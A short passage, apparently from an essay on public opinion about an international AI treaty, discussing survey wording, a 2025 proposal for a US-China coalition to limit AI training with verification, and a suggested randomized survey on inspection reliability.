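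American respondents' interest in these details is reasonably consistent with their indifference to "international" rules in the later experiment. Every proposal here was a global agreement, so people who would have preferred none still had to pick one. The phrase "global enforcement" is also attractive, but it doesn't specify who would inspect whom or what would happen to a country that broke the rules.

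In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Verification is central to their plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

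No survey seems to have asked about an AI treaty while mentioning both inspections and the possibility of cheating. A useful survey would randomly assign people to three groups. It would tell one group that inspectors could reliably detect violations, tell another that they would probably miss some, and tell the third nothing about detection. It would also mention that foreign inspectors would enter American data centers. Polls on atomic inspection in 1946 and the nuclear freeze in 1982 suggest that both details would strongly affect people's answers.
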